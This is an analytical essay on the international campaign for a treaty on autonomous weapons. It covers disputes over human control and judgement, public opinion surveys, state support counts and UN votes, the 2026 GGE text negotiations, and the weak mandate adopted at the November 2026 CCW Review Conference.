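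*Armed Robots*, an article in The New Republic, argued that it would be morally wrong not to pursue research into whatever reduction in harm the technology allows. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, returned to the dispute over the technology's potential in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Three critics had accused him of having too much faith in it, and he doubted that he and they would ever agree.

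Comparative trials could narrow the disagreement if human crews and autonomous systems faced the same targets, with civilians present and an enemy trying to deceive them. But civilian harm depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy, and an army that makes each strike more precise may also carry out many more of them. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection allowed the United States to hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time in Iran in 2026, and that civilians died. Those systems helped humans select targets, but the same concern applies to autonomous weapons.

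### Human control or human judgement

Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained the phrase to the GGE in August 2018 in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons, settings and functions of the same weapon. A missile defence system may need very little, since no gunner could react fast enough.

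The paper distinguishes judgement from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but approve each strike by reflex, with hardly any judgement. A machine can also take control away from a person and carry out that person's intentions better. For example, the US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

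Article 36 and the United States make the same point about approval by reflex, and they agree that people can direct a weapon by limiting where it operates. The United States adds that the commander must make the legal judgements on distinction and proportionality, even when the weapon has sophisticated autonomous functions.

They disagree on whether the law requires human control. The United States says existing treaties require combatants to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. In its view, control can help them do so, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The United States also objects that governments interpret "human control" in conflicting ways, and that technology would soon make any detailed standard obsolete. Turkey took the same legal position in September 2026, when its delegate said that the draft's references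 to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The charge of vagueness applies equally to both phrases. Article 36 had already replied that "appropriate" leaves the same question open, and the United States more or less agrees in its paper, which presents the lack of a fixed level as an advantage. The difference is that other states could invoke a treaty duty, while each military applies its own policy to itself. Anderson and Waxman raise the harder problem that automation advances in small steps. Well before a weapon is fully autonomous, the machine may contribute more to a lethal decision than the person does, so a treaty would have to define the step at which the weapon becomes unlawful.

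The campaigners' best legal evidence is treaty wording that places duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. This supports the view that humans must make certain judgements, but it doesn't cover how closely they must supervise the weapon afterwards. A customary rule would exist only if states followed a practice because they believed the law required it, and Turkey's statement is evidence against such a belief.

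The American answer on accountability is also incomplete. In the paper, the United States says that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that personnel remain responsible for their decisions to use force. It also describes tests and training to make "unintended engagements", including accidental attacks that kill civilians, rarer. But its answer to such accidents is mainly prevention, which leaves open the gap in criminal responsibility that Human Rights Watch described.

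### What the public thinks

The campaigners base their appeal to public opinion on the Martens Clause, which the United States reads differently. In its August 2018 paper, the United States quotes the International Court of Justice, which called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. It reads the clause as showing that general principles already cover new weapons.

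The campaign commissioned the largest opinion polls. In *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), the research company Ipsos reports an online survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries. On average, 61% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. Ipsos's earlier *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports 61% opposition in 26 countries in 2018 and 56% in 2017.

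The interviewers first told people that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones of the day. They then asked how people felt about using such weapons in war. The wording is fairly neutral, although the interviewers mentioned morality before anyone answered. They did not mention a treaty, or limits that a commander might set. Among those opposed, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, or roughly 40% of everyone polled.

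The country results suggest that public opinion is a poor guide to government policy. India was the only country with majority support, at 56%, while 73% of respondents in Turkey were opposed, yet both governments resist a treaty. Ipsos also warns that its samples in ten countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The ten include China, India, Israel, Russia and Turkey, so the polls are least representative in several of the countries that matter most to the talks.

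Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, tested whether such opposition depends on context. He started from the survey Article 36 had cited, which Carpenter (2013) described in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*. In that survey, active-duty troops were the most opposed group. Horowitz asked one group of Americans a similar question with no context. Others read scenarios in which the weapons protected US troops or worked better than the alternatives, and some were told that the weapons worked no better.

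In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition means autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause. When respondents were given no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz used a convenience sample rather than a representative one, and took no position on a ban.

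Charli Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had tested reasons to like the weapons but no scenario in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also distinguished conscience, which concerns what people think is right, from opinion, and argued that a scenario about saving American soldiers invites people to think about what is useful. In her survey, where people explained their answers in their own words, most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience, and that political leaders will always frame the issue for a public that knows little about it.

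Carpenter is right that the survey's design could not show how far opposition might rise. But she also writes that 50% of respondents remained strongly opposed after reading favourable scenarios. It is hard to measure how much opposition survived from that figure, because it is higher than the 48% who opposed the weapons with no scenario.

Later surveys support part of each position. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which the Peace Research Center Prague summarises in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects on support in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six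 military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but respondents did not reject military AI in general, and those who saw AI as beneficial were considerably more supportive.

The surveys show that dislike of machines killing on their own is widespread, and that information about safety and usefulness can change how strongly people hold it. A poll that described a proposed treaty and its drawbacks would be more useful to the negotiators. Even a large majority would not resolve the lawyers' disagreement over the Martens Clause.

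### Rules first, legal form later

Some governments outside the pro-treaty camp do not reject new rules. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, published by the Arms Control Association in 2024, lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as either opposed to a treaty or undecided. Some governments were willing to agree on what the rules should say first and decide later whether to make them binding, and the GGE's mandate was worded the same way.

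The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave practical reasons for agreeing on a text before deciding its legal form. He told Reuters in March 2026 that technology would overtake the talks if states waited, and that even a non-binding text was hard to agree on. Once they had a text, the Review Conference could decide to open negotiations on a protocol. Without one, some countries might write a treaty elsewhere, which the major military powers could more easily stay out of. The Russian Federation had already told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that the CCW was the best place for the subject. Putting off the decision on legal form therefore keeps the sceptics in the talks. It also suits governments that share the American worry about standards going out of date.

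The drawback is that states can accept the same sentence and mean different things by it. Turkey called the draft a "solid basis" for further work and was ready to join consensus on it. Its delegate said in the same statement that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that "must" in the text referred only to obligations each state already had. Brazil and Ireland, which want a treaty, could read the same paragraphs as the start of one.

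## Whether the campaign has changed state positions

Far more governments ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons today than when the campaign began. But they had other reasons to change their minds, including the use of drones in Ukraine, so the increase alone does not prove that the campaign caused it. Votes and counts of supportive states show how far governments have moved, but the wording of the GGE's drafts is closer to evidence of influence because it shows whose ideas governments were willing to write down.

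### The campaign's counts

Most of the figures in circulation come from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots. The project's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that, as of 4 September, 130 states had expressed general support for a binding instrument since the monitoring began, and 76 wanted to start negotiations on the basis of the GGE's text. Of those 76, 70 are CCW parties, a majority of the 128.

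The monitors count a state if it states the position itself or joins a group statement. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025, and the total reached 46 by the end of that year. Another 26 were added during the March 2026 session, when the African Group made a joint statement, which accounts for the jump Varella reported that month. Four more followed in September. The monitors publish their list, so anyone can check the count. A government that signs a regional statement may be less committed than one that argues for a treaty in its own name.

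"Support" means different things in the two totals. Automated Decision Research acknowledges that some of the 76 states have not explicitly backed a legal instrument, so that figure includes governments that are only willing to negotiate. The 76 states were also referring to drafts that circulated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the GGE cut the text. The 130 figure is a running total based on statements made over several years, and it includes states outside the CCW.

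The campaign announced a third figure midway through the week of the Review Conference, under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. News reports gave similar numbers but described them more loosely. According to the Swiss report quoted by Ziegler, nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, says more than 100 were pushing for new law and mentions China and Iran among those expressing "support or willingness" for a protocol. If the campaign also counted willingness, its 98 would include some governments that would accept a protocol but had not asked for one.

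In July 2018 Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a ban. Support has grown since then, but part of the rise from 26 to 130 comes from a change in what the coalition asks for. Since 2019 it has asked for a treaty that bans some systems and regulates the rest, which is easier for a government with a modern army to support.

Support for a binding instrument is also lower among the governments that speak most often. In the March 2026 session, 26 countries spoke five times or more, Russia most often. By the monitors' count, 13 of the 26 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

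### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority and includes states that never joined the CCW. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
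| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | An advance to negotiations on an instrument |

About as many governments voted for the 2026 resolution, which asked for negotiations, as for the 2023 resolution, which asked for a report. This is modest evidence of a shift, since a call for negotiations would have been more controversial in 2023. But the 2026 resolution asked for "an instrument" without specifying a binding one, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it. At least 33 of the governments that voted for it are not on the campaign's list of treaty supporters.

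The most important change went against the campaign. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, but against in 2025. It voted against again on 29 October 2026, together with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### From "meaningful human control" to the GGE's text

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The GGE never adopted it, but by 2025 its drafts used a similar one. That year the chair circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists among the working papers. The new phrase reads like a compromise between the campaigners' word "control" and the words "appropriate" and "judgement", which had been in the Pentagon's directive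 since 2012.

The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December is closer to Article 36's position in substance than in terminology. It describes human judgement and control as "needed" for the use of these weapons to comply with international law. States should ensure both by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and either people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself. Article 36 had made the argument about area and time in its 2013 memo to delegates. But the United States also accepts that people can direct a weapon by limiting where it operates, so the similarity does not show that the idea reached the draft through campaigners.

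In September 2025, Pakistan distinguished judgement from control. It used judgement to cover legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and control to mean the ability to act on the answers by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. This account comes from *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 that compares the June 2026 draft with the final report. The distinction matters because the American alternative of March 2026, "good faith human judgement and care", kept judgement and dropped control. According to Varella, many delegations rejected this wording as too weak to protect civilians.

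The July 2026 draft report kept the words "judgement" and "control". Its paragraph 36 required humans to exercise both and listed four practical measures. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep that level of detail. But it also pointed out that the chair had dropped a rule from earlier drafts limiting the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers, by contrast, is a military target only while it carries them, and may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

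The ICRC proposed a paragraph that would prohibit weapons triggered by the presence of a person. It thought such weapons would endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers in almost any realistic battle. The campaign had wanted the same prohibition for years. Governments adopted the language of control, which leaves room for interpretation, but did not accept the one prohibition that would have ruled out a whole class of weapons however well a commander supervised them.

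### The September 2026 session

In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to retain every element of the draft related to meaningful human control. At the GGE's last session, which began on 31 August, several governments asked for deletions.

States disagreed over a requirement that they be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works. On 2 September Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what some of these terms meant. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham, an observer, offered definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Turkey said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended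 attacks. None of the four terms is in the final report, according to Hankyoreh 21.

Another sentence was about a ban on using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Israel argued that the law requires commanders to make a reasonable assessment based on the information they have, not to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States thought another paragraph already covered the point. Austria's delegation was baffled, because the sentence had long been in the draft and nobody had objected to it before, but it was deleted as well.

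Much of the final bargaining took place with the cameras off, as American and Russian diplomats worked through the text for about 15 hours, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation. Each side had about ten lawyers, a team nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Tan (2026) adds in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that civil society observers had left the room. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions.

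The GGE made other cuts too. Human Rights Watch reports that it removed the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed the scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law. Hankyoreh 21's comparison with the June draft lists further deletions:

- the requirement to review later changes to a weapon's targeting functions for compliance with the law
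- the limit on how many attacks a weapon may carry out on its own
- the rule against changing a weapon's targets or mission without human approval
- the commitment not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully

The Post also reported the removal of a requirement that people check AI-identified targets before a strike. According to Tan, several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump had ordered the department to revise in June. American negotiators may therefore have been avoiding international commitments to rules their government was about to rewrite.

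The outcome on human control is less clear. Delegations argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". In the second, "human" applies only to judgement, and Portugal and Pakistan were among those who insisted on the first. Hankyoreh 21 says in a subheading that the United States and others took "human control" out. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the report as affirming that the law requires human control and judgement, and it considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

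The GGE also agreed for the first time on a full set of elements, including a description of the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, calls this "a significant diplomatic breakthrough". But Sari has doubts about the description. Earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts the weapon needs in order to work. The final version covers weapons and components "operating together", which could include a distant sensor that is merely capable of feeding data into an attack. Governments would then have to decide whether to review that sensor as part of a weapon.

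The session is the best test of the campaign's influence on the text. For more than two years, the campaign's allies defended most of the wording it wanted, but governments opposed to a treaty removed much of it in a few days. The final text is weak evidence of what most governments wanted, because a sentence could survive only if nobody objected to it.

### How the phrase reached the Netherlands

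The Netherlands adopted the campaigners' concept of meaningful human control early. In October 2015 two Dutch advisory councils, one on international affairs and the other on international law, published joint advice to the government titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. The government accepted the standard in 2016 but did not accept a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, which the councils had also advised against.

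Under the councils' own interpretation of the phrase, people could exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop" by choosing the target, the weapon and the circumstances of an attack beforehand, even if nobody could stop the weapon after launch. Article 36 also values limits set in advance, but it wants some means of timely intervention. The phrase, which came from a small British NGO, had become Dutch policy within three years, though in a form that allowed weapons many campaigners wanted to ban.

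PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, co-founded the coalition, so the campaign was represented in the Netherlands. NGOs may plausibly have influenced Dutch policy directly, but the clearest evidence of their influence is its vocabulary. Robert in den Bosch's work as chair of the GGE also calls for caution. A chair has to find words that every delegation can accept, so his text cannot be read as his own government's position.

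### Comparison with earlier campaigns

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, looking at how each presented the issue, which actors it worked with and which institution it chose. They concluded that the campaign on autonomous weapons was unlikely to get a binding instrument in the CCW because it had copied its strategy from the earlier, successful campaigns without adapting it enough to a different problem. They recommended changing the forum, the arguments and the kind of rules the campaign asked for.

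A ban like the one on landmines is harder to write for autonomous weapons, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, often in small steps, and it may have legitimate military uses. Landmines are recognisable objects with a long record of injuring civilians. The coalition had already partly addressed this problem in 2019, when it proposed a general duty to keep human control alongside its prohibitions.

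The comparison with earlier campaigns looks strongest after 2026 on the choice of forum. Governments banned blinding lasers inside the CCW in 1995. On landmines and cluster munitions, like-minded governments left the CCW and concluded treaties elsewhere in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and they would probably also stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated outside the CCW. The comparison is limited because all three earlier campaigns ended in a treaty. Without a failed campaign among the cases, it is difficult to tell which parts of their strategy mattered.

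### The mandate of November 2026

Governments brought very different proposals to the Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the question, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline. According to Løvold, it also told states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

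The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia opposed any formal negotiations. The Europeans were divided. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. It also lists the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules. Belgium, Ireland and Austria were among the strongest supporters of a treaty.

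Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed through the last night. On Friday afternoon the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. This became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

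At about two in the morning, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but Stanciuc also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the United States had looked for a compromise.

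The conference adopted the weaker text, under which government experts are to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and report back in 2028. It kept Schialer's end date instead of granting the American request for five years. The campaigners got a continued process with an end date, but they did not get the protocol or the word "negotiate" in the text.

The campaign's closest allies accepted the kind of open-ended mandate that it had asked them to reject. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Campaigners had helped assemble a majority, but they could not persuade it to abandon a forum that includes the military powers.

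Switzerland's ambassador presided over the conference, and its foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark called the decision "an empty agreement" and urged dissatisfied governments to take the issue to another forum.
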